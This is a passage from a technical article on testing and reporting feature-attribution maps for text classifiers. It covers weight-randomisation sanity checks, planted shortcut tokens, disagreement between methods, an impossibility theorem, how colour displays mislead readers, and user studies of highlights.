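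Huang and Chan also ran a version of the test that keeps the attention weights from the original text, so the model can't redirect its attention when words are removed. In this version, Grad-ELLM dropped to seventh of nine methods on comprehensiveness with Llama but stayed first with Mistral. The ranking of methods therefore depends on the model, the dataset and what the test holds fixed, and a single average is a poor basis for choosing a method.

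### Randomising the model's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed testing maps by changing the model instead of erasing parts of the input. A map that shows what a model has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. The researchers replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the maps at each step. They also compared maps from normal networks with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels, which can memorise their training images but only guess on new ones.

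Plain gradient maps changed when layers of the network were made random, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, gave the same maps however many layers were random. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had become random, because both methods multiply by the pixel values. Randomising the layers scrambled the signs of the attributions almost at once, but a person looking at the picture could easily miss that.

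Two teams adapted the test to text in 2021 and reached different conclusions. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, randomised a BERT sentiment classifier layer by layer. The integrated-gradients maps immediately lost their resemblance to the originals, with a median similarity close to zero. The team argues that adding up a word's embedding coordinates cancels most of the pattern that comes from the input. They averaged their measurements over only ten sentences.

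In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) used four transformer encoders and four datasets. They measured the overlap between two maps by taking the top quarter of the tokens in each and dividing the number of shared tokens by the number that appeared in either. They first compared maps from two models that differed only in the random starting weights of their final layers, then maps from a trained model and an "untrained" one. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by erasing random sets of words.

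| Method | Overlap between two trained models | Overlap between a trained and an untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

Only KernelSHAP clearly distinguished the trained model from the untrained one. But Zafar and colleagues randomised only the layers on top of the encoder, and the encoder's trained weights may well make the same words stand out in both models. They also reduced each gradient to its length, which has no sign, while Kokhlikyan and colleagues used signed sums. A random output layer can reverse the signs while leaving the same words influential, so both results may be right.

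Zafar and colleagues also counted how many tokens they had to blank out, in order of importance, before the prediction changed. Every method needed fewer tokens than a random order, even on the untrained model, and they treat this as a failure. That seems too harsh, since a network with random weights still responds to some words more than others, so a faithful map of it should beat a random one. The finding is a better argument against a common reading of erasure tests, because it shows that a map can beat random deletion without reflecting anything the model learned from its data.

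Two trained classifiers can agree on every label in a test set and still rely on different words, especially when a review contains several words of praise, so less than full overlap between their maps may be correct. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) repeated the comparison with attention-based maps and special training meant to make them more robust. The overlap was 0.41 to 0.56 between trained models and 0.12 to 0.28 between a trained model and an untrained one. *More Than Words* (2021) reports that maps of whole sentences did better than maps of words in both comparisons when SHAP was used to make the maps, but in only one when integrated gradients was used.

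Whether a method passes can also depend on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. When an image contains a single object, a map has little else to highlight, whatever the weights are. Passing shows that a map depends on the weights, but not that it depends on them in the right way.

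### Planting a shortcut

To check whether a map is right, one needs a model whose important words are known in advance. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, made such models by inserting invented tokens, found nowhere in the original texts, into copies of real training examples and setting the labels to match. The copies made the training data 20 per cent larger.

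The tests used three kinds of cue. In the simplest, a single token determines the label. In the second, a token determines the label only if another special token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the label. The last two resemble real shortcuts such as "3 out of 10" in a film review, where "3" means nothing by itself.

The team then verified that the models used the cue by testing them on new texts that all contained it. The models were right at least 99.7 per cent of the time, while models trained on the original data scored 50 per cent, so only the cue could explain the success. On ordinary texts, the models' accuracy fell by no more than 0.6 points on average.

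A good map should rank the cue's tokens highest. For Treebank sentences, the table shows the fraction of top-ranked tokens that belong to the cue, counting only the top token for the single-token cue and the top two for the others. A value near 0.5 for a two-token cue usually means that only one of its tokens ranked in the top two.

| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, with context | LSTM, ordered | BERT, single | BERT, with context | BERT, ordered |
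|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Average of the gradient's coordinates | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
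| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

No method was best for both models. Gradient length was nearly perfect on BERT, scoring at least 0.87 on every dataset, but on the LSTM it often found only half of a two-token cue. Gradient times input did well on the LSTM but badly on BERT. A method that found a single-token cue didn't always find the other kinds, so a test that plants only one word is too easy.

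Small implementation decisions affected the results as much as the choice of method. On BERT, averaging the gradient's coordinates instead of taking its length lowered the result from 0.99 to 0.41. This may partly explain why plain gradients did so poorly for Hase and colleagues, who added up the coordinates. For integrated gradients with a mask baseline, explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered the single-token result from 0.71 to 0.48. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 rarely helped.

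This is the most convincing of these tests for debugging a classifier, because it resembles that task and checks the map against a known fact about the model. But it covers only strong cues made of a few tokens. An ordinary review has no single decisive token, and a method that reliably finds a planted one may still misjudge how "not" and "good" combine. The results also come from only one training run per model. Readers can repeat the procedure on their own classifier and data, which is safer than assuming that the BERT results apply to them.

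### Disagreement between methods

Bastings and colleagues show a Treebank sentence in which gradient length ranked the token "eastwood" most important, LIME and gradient times input ranked it least important, and integrated gradients ranked it in the middle. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how common such conflicts are. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 said they often ran into these conflicts.

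They derived six measures from the interviews. Feature agreement is the share of the top k words that two maps have in common, and rank agreement also requires the words to be in the same position. If one map's top three are "hate", "movie" and "I", and the other's are "hate", "I" and "the", feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 1/3. Two stricter measures add the requirement that signs match, one to feature agreement and the other to rank agreement. The last two compare how the maps order a chosen set of words, one by rank correlation and the other pair by pair.

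One study compared six explanation methods on an LSTM that sorts news by topic, using the 11 words each method ranked highest, about a quarter of a typical text. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Feature agreement was higher, at 0.61 between gradients and gradient times input. Gradient methods agreed more with one another than with LIME or KernelSHAP.

The team showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the answers, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know. The explanations were for a model that predicts reoffending risk from seven variables, so the conflicts were much simpler than those in a 40-word text.

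Two maps can conflict without either being wrong, since their methods may measure different things. Maps that agree may also be unfaithful. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models to increase agreement between explanation methods, so a developer can increase it without improving the methods themselves. A conflict is most useful as a reason to run the model on the disputed words.

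### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what a large family of maps can reveal. The limit applies to every method that satisfies both completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

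Suppose someone wants to know from an attribution whether raising an input slightly would raise or lower the output. The theorem states that no rule based only on the attribution can be reliably better than guessing:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose "rising" is the default answer. Specificity is then the guaranteed chance of answering "rising" when the output rises, and sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of answering "falling" when the output falls. A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit. The same holds for any other pair of local behaviours, such as "sensitive to this input" and "not sensitive".

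A function of one variable shows why an attribution that satisfies completeness may not reveal how a model behaves near an input. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. The function f(x) = x rises throughout this range, while another function rises from 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5 and then falls, following 2 − x. Both equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any method that satisfies completeness gives both an attribution of 1, even though one is rising near the input and the other is falling. The attribution depends on the function's values far from the input, which a flexible model can vary without changing its behaviour nearby.

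The proof assumes that the input can vary within an interval and that the baseline gives some weight to values outside the neighbourhood of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include piecewise linear functions, as moderately sized neural networks do. The result covers the worst case over all such models, so attribution methods could do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, but none trained on text. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

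The proof does not apply directly to deleting a word, because a word is either present or absent, though Bilodeau and colleagues say that it extends to inputs with more than a few distinct values. The difficulty still arises with words. Scorer A and the additive scorer have identical maps for "not good", but their scores change differently when "not" is removed.

The theorem leaves several options open. The usual attributions are reliable for a linear model, and the plain gradient is accurate for a small enough change to the input. For larger changes, one can run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity to any of ten inputs more than 90 per cent of the time without false alarms, provided the output can't change too steeply. Deleting a single word and running the model once shows the effect of that deletion.

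*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that, for some very simple functions of correlated inputs, scores for groups of inputs can succeed where scores for single inputs fail. This supports the case for scoring phrases.

A recent test on a language model fits the theorem well. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used SHAP and integrated gradients to score 116 sparse-autoencoder features, then changed each feature while the model was running, a technique known as steering. When a linear classifier read the features, the size of an attribution had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effect. The attribution's sign had almost no relation to the direction of the effect (a correlation of −0.05), which the classifier's own weights predicted better (0.41). Results for SHAP and integrated gradients were much the same when a small neural network replaced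 the linear classifier. In this experiment, the maps were therefore a weak guide to which features mattered and didn't show the direction of their effects.

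## Drawing, reading and reporting a map

Even a faithful attribution can mislead people once it becomes a picture. The analyst may convert the numbers to colours in a way that distorts them, and readers may misjudge the colours by eye.

### Scaling one row of scores in two ways

Suppose a method gives the words of "We arrived on a Tuesday." the attributions below, and the strongest word in the collection of reviews scores 2. The analyst can give full colour to the strongest word in either the sentence or the collection. A minus sign stands for the colour of evidence against "positive".

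| | We | arrived | on | a | Tuesday | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0 | −0.08 | 0.02 |
| Colour, scaling within the sentence | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0% | −100% | 25% |
| Colour, scaling across the collection | 1% | 2% | 1% | 0% | −4% | 1% |

In the first picture, "Tuesday" looks like strong evidence against the film. The second is almost blank, which is more accurate, because no word here matters much. Scaling within the sentence is therefore useful for ranking the words of one text, but not for comparing texts.

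Scaling across a collection has the opposite problem, because one extreme score can make everything else pale. In the 2016 erasure study, "masterpiece" scored 104, so a word scoring 8 would get about 8 per cent of the full colour. The analyst can cap the scale, for instance at the score that 99 per cent of words fall below. Either way, the picture needs a numbered colour key.

Maps made by different methods usually need separate scales. Huang and Chan found that the average score differs a lot between methods, so on a shared scale one method's map may look more decisive only because its numbers are larger.

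### Signs, cut-offs and word pieces

A map that shows only absolute values can hide a difference in sign between methods. In toy scorer A, the gradient gives "good" −1 and "not" −3.5, while integrated gradients give 0.5 and −2. If "not" gets full colour in both maps, "good" gets 29 per cent in the first and 25 per cent in the second. The two maps look the same, although "good" pushes the score down according to the gradient and up according to integrated gradients.

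A two-colour scale avoids this if white stands for exactly zero. Some programs instead stretch the colours from the lowest score to the highest. With the gradient's scores, "good" would then get the colour of the strongest positive evidence, even though its score is −1.

Signed scores may also make a display easier to use. In *CoAX* (2026), 20 students predicted a model's decisions from tables with five attributes. Those who saw unsigned importance scores used three strategies, and some looked for patterns in the scores while ignoring the attributes' values. With signed attributions, there was one common strategy.

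Another common choice is to colour only the top 10 per cent of tokens, which is two tokens in a text of 20. The map looks the same whether those two hold 90 per cent of the total attribution or 15 per cent, so the caption should give their share. Ahmed and colleagues remove common words before drawing their map so that only the most influential tokens stand out. Filtering by word type is riskier because standard lists of common words often include "not", and without it a map of "not good" would show only "good".

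Many models split rarer words into pieces, and the analyst has to combine the pieces' scores. If "un", "watch" and "able" score −0.6, 0.3 and −0.1, then "unwatchable" gets −0.4 as a sum, −0.13 as an average and −0.6 if it takes the score furthest from zero. A sum suits integrated gradients, as it does when combining token scores for a whole sentence. Summing gradient lengths, which are never negative, favours words with many pieces, so three pieces of 0.3 add up to 0.9 and outrank an unsplit word with 0.6.

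### How people read coloured words

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether readers understand what the colours show. They gave 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from English reviews. They shaded each word's background at random, from white to deep red, so its colour was unrelated to the word's length or meaning. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to about 7,500 ratings to estimate how much each property of a word or sentence affected the ratings.

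They repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, and again in English with 60 people and real integrated gradients. The table shows which properties had a statistically significant effect on the ratings.

| Property | English, random colours | German, random colours | English, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour intensity | yes | yes | yes |
| Word length | yes | yes | yes |
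| Sentence length | yes | yes | no |
| How many sentences the person had already seen | yes | yes | no |
| Rank of the word's colour within the sentence | yes | no | yes |
| Sentiment of the word | yes | not tested | no |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes |
| Position in the sentence, capitals, grammatical role | no | yes | no |

In the first study, colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, so people broadly read the map as intended. But word length also mattered in all three studies. In the first, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured area, and then fell. Ratings were also lower for words in long sentences. They were higher for words with strong sentiment, which suggests that people mixed the model's reasons with their own. One worker gave a red full stop only a 3 because it was unclear why a full stop would matter.

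That last error is serious for debugging, because if a classifier does rely on punctuation, readers may discount the part of the map that shows it.

In the third study, Schuff and colleagues also tried two remedies. One was a bar chart with a bar of the same width for every word, which removed the effect of word length. The other adjusted the colours to cancel the biases measured in the first study. It removed the drift in ratings over the session, but word length now distorted the ratings in a different way. Most of the other biases remained with both displays. Bars are therefore the better choice when readers compare words of different lengths. They also have a visible zero and maximum, which colours lack.

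The colours of neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) ran a similar study with 100 people and sentences from Wikipedia. With random colours, a strongly coloured word on the left made the next word seem more important if the two formed a phrase, like "New York", and less important if they did not. With SHAP values, the neighbour on the right had the stronger influence within phrases. A reader may therefore overrate "York" because of the colour of "New", which is a reason to colour such phrases as one unit.

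### Whether highlights help people predict a model

A person who understands a model should be able to predict its output. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), 30 crowdworkers studied 40 film reviews with a sentiment model's predictions and highlighted words, then guessed the model's output on 20 new reviews without highlights. The model had misclassified half of the reviews, so people couldn't succeed just by judging the sentiment themselves. They were right 68 per cent of the time after seeing LIME's highlights, 69 per cent after attention highlights and 75 per cent after random ones. With about ten people per group, the higher score for random highlights may be due to chance, but the results don't suggest that LIME or attention highlights helped.

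People's opinion of a map is a poor substitute for such a test. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, had people predict a detector's decisions before and after seeing explanations. Participants rated LIME the most useful of three methods, yet their predictions got worse after they saw its explanations. SHAP did best, though some of the change between rounds may come from practice.

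Uninformative maps can also do harm. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) describes an experiment with images in which people who saw maps unrelated to the classifier predicted its decisions less well than people who saw no maps. A study therefore needs both irrelevant maps and no maps as controls, since people might do better with real maps than with irrelevant ones but still worse than with none.

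Some studies have found that displays help, mostly in tasks where people act on them. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reviews several of these studies. In one, participants used word-importance displays to improve an email classifier. In another, the displays helped people decide which of two classifiers to trust when the one with the higher test accuracy would not generalise well. Participants then improved a classifier by removing features that looked unlikely to generalise. In *What's the Difference?* (2025), people looked for systematic differences between two groups of language-model outputs. Showing them characteristic token patterns significantly increased the share of real differences they found and slightly reduced false finds. In these tasks, people worked with patterns across many texts, which may be easier than predicting single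 outputs from a few maps.

Whether a display picks out words or sentences also seems to matter. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used the language model GPT-5-mini as the reader. They gave it a passage, a question and another model's answer, and asked it to predict that model's answer to a second question about the passage. Naming the most important word changed GPT-5-mini's accuracy by between −1.1 and 0.6 percentage points for the three models tested. Naming the most important sentence raised it by 9.9 to 16.9 points, and showing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised it by 18.4 to 24.0.

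Part of such a gain may come from help with the passage rather than insight into the model. When Hong and Roth used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models, accuracy still rose by an average of 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama itself. It is also unclear how well these results apply to people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models standing in for readers can bypass the explanation.

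### Whether highlights help people catch errors

Many readers of highlighted text only want to know whether an answer is right. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, had language models mark the facts in a question and the places in their answers that used those facts. The models write these highlights themselves, so they are not attributions, but they look much the same to a reader. In their experiment, 63 students judged whether answers were correct, with at most two minutes for each answer.

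| | Average time | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| With highlights | 47 seconds | 84.5% | 54.8% |
| Without highlights | 62 seconds | 78.8% | 72.2% |

Highlights made people faster and more inclined to accept an answer, whether or not it was right. Based on these figures, highlights improve overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 75 per cent of the time. Many models are, and Nguyen and colleagues expect a net benefit on real datasets. But people accepted 45 per cent of the wrong answers with highlights, compared with 28 per cent without them, which makes highlights a poor choice wherever missing an error is worse than making a needless check.

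Highlights that point to likely errors have the opposite purpose, and they did better. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 professional translators corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Some saw plain text, while others saw highlights based on a trained quality model, the translation system's own uncertainty or other translators' earlier corrections. The researchers had planted 13 critical errors. Translators with highlights corrected 16 to 20 per cent more of them, but they were not consistently faster and mostly thought the highlights had not helped.

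Sarti and colleagues also tested whether the highlights marked real problems or merely prompted people to edit, by comparing the highlighted words with the edits of translators who had seen no highlights. All three kinds of highlight matched those edits better than random highlights did, so they carried information. But their effect on behaviour varied. Italian translators edited more than twice as much with highlights as without, while Dutch translators edited a third less.

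Written explanations often compare well with highlights. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, written reasoning reduced how often people were wrong when the AI's suggestion was right, while highlighting had no significant effect. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues asked 166 people to compare word highlights for a fake-review detector with explanations written by a language model. Participants found the written explanations more understandable, satisfying and persuasive. These ratings are opinions, and a persuasive explanation is dangerous if it misdescribes the detector.

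### Errors of inference

Even when the drawing is sound and the reader is careful, the most common remaining mistake is probably to show the examples that look right. If a worthless method produces a sensible-looking map for one sentence in five, someone who looks through 20 sentences has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one to print. The top examples for a BERT neuron misled readers in a similar way. A random sample, with a count of how many maps fit the claim, is much harder to misread.

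A flawed model can also produce a sensible map. A map that highlights "hate" in "I hate the movie." is compatible with a classifier that calls any text containing "hate" negative. Running the classifier on "I hate that it had to end" would test this, while more maps of ordinary complaints would not. A strange map can result from a fault in the model rather than the method, as it did with a model that ignored "Broncos" in a question about that team.

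A third mistake is to explain a model's accuracy by the sharpness of its maps. The LSTM of 2015, for example, had both sharper maps and higher accuracy than the simple recurrent network. But the way a map is drawn can also make it sharper. Squaring relative scores of 100, 50 and 25 per cent gives 100, 25 and 6 per cent without changing the model. Attention sinks also make maps sharp but uninformative. To support a link between sharpness and accuracy, one would have to train many models, measure sharpness in the same way for each and check whether it correlates with accuracy.

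A map of one sentence supports a claim only about that sentence. "Not" may be decisive in "not good" and irrelevant in "Whether or not you like musicals, go and see it". A general claim can have exceptions even if 20 randomly chosen sentences all fit it. If 14 per cent of all sentences were exceptions, a random sample of 20 would contain none of them about one time in twenty.

### "Not good", from question to report

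Suppose someone asks why toy scorer A labels "not good" negative, and whether it treats "good" as praise. The output to explain is the score for "positive" minus the score for "negative", which is −1.5 for this phrase. The units are the two words, and the baseline is the empty text, which scores 0.

Depending on the method, "good" receives −1, 0.5 or 2. All of these numbers are correct, and each answers a different question.

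| Method | Score of "good" | Question | What one may write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −1 | What would a slight change to "good" do here? | "Next to 'not', making 'good' slightly stronger lowers the score, at a rate of 1 per unit." |
| Erasing the word | −1 | What does the phrase lose without "good"? | "Deleting 'good' from 'not good' raises the score by 1." |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | What is the word's share of the change from the empty text? | "On a straight path from the empty text, 'good' accounts for +0.5 of the total change of −1.5." |
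| Shapley value | 0.5 | What does "good" add on average? | "Averaged over both orders of adding the words, 'good' raises the score by 0.5." |
| The word on its own | 2 | What does "good" do without "not"? | "On its own, 'good' scores 2." |

None of these results justifies writing "the model thinks 'good' is negative", though many readers would interpret a map with −1 on the word that way. The question about praise concerns "good" without "not", so the relevant number is 2. The question about the label needs the scores of both words and their interaction. With only two words, four runs of the scorer give all of these numbers, and a short table shows them more clearly than any colouring.

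The report could then read: "The scorer gives 'good' 2, 'not' −0.5 and 'not good' −1.5, so the phrase scores 3 less than the sum of its words. In this one example, 'good' scores as praise on its own, and adding 'not' turns the score negative."

Testing a real classifier would take a few more steps. If it was trained only on full reviews, the analyst should replace the fragments with sentences such as "The food was good" and "The food was not good". Replacing "not" with "very" or "really" would show whether any added word has the same effect. The analyst should also compare erasing "not" with erasing a randomly chosen word. Before claiming anything about negation in general, the analyst should repeat these tests with a random sample of adjectives and report how often the score changed direction.

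### What a report should state

- The output explained, such as a class score, a difference between scores or a probability, and the label it belongs to.
- The unit (tokens, words, phrases or sentences) and the rule for combining word pieces.
- The method and its settings, including the number of steps or runs and how a gradient became one number per word.
- The baseline, or what replaced the erased text.
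- The scaling: which score gets full colour, whether colours show signs, and any cut-off or filter.
- How the analyst chose the examples, and how many others they looked at.
- The faithfulness test and its result.
- The result of the same test for random scores.
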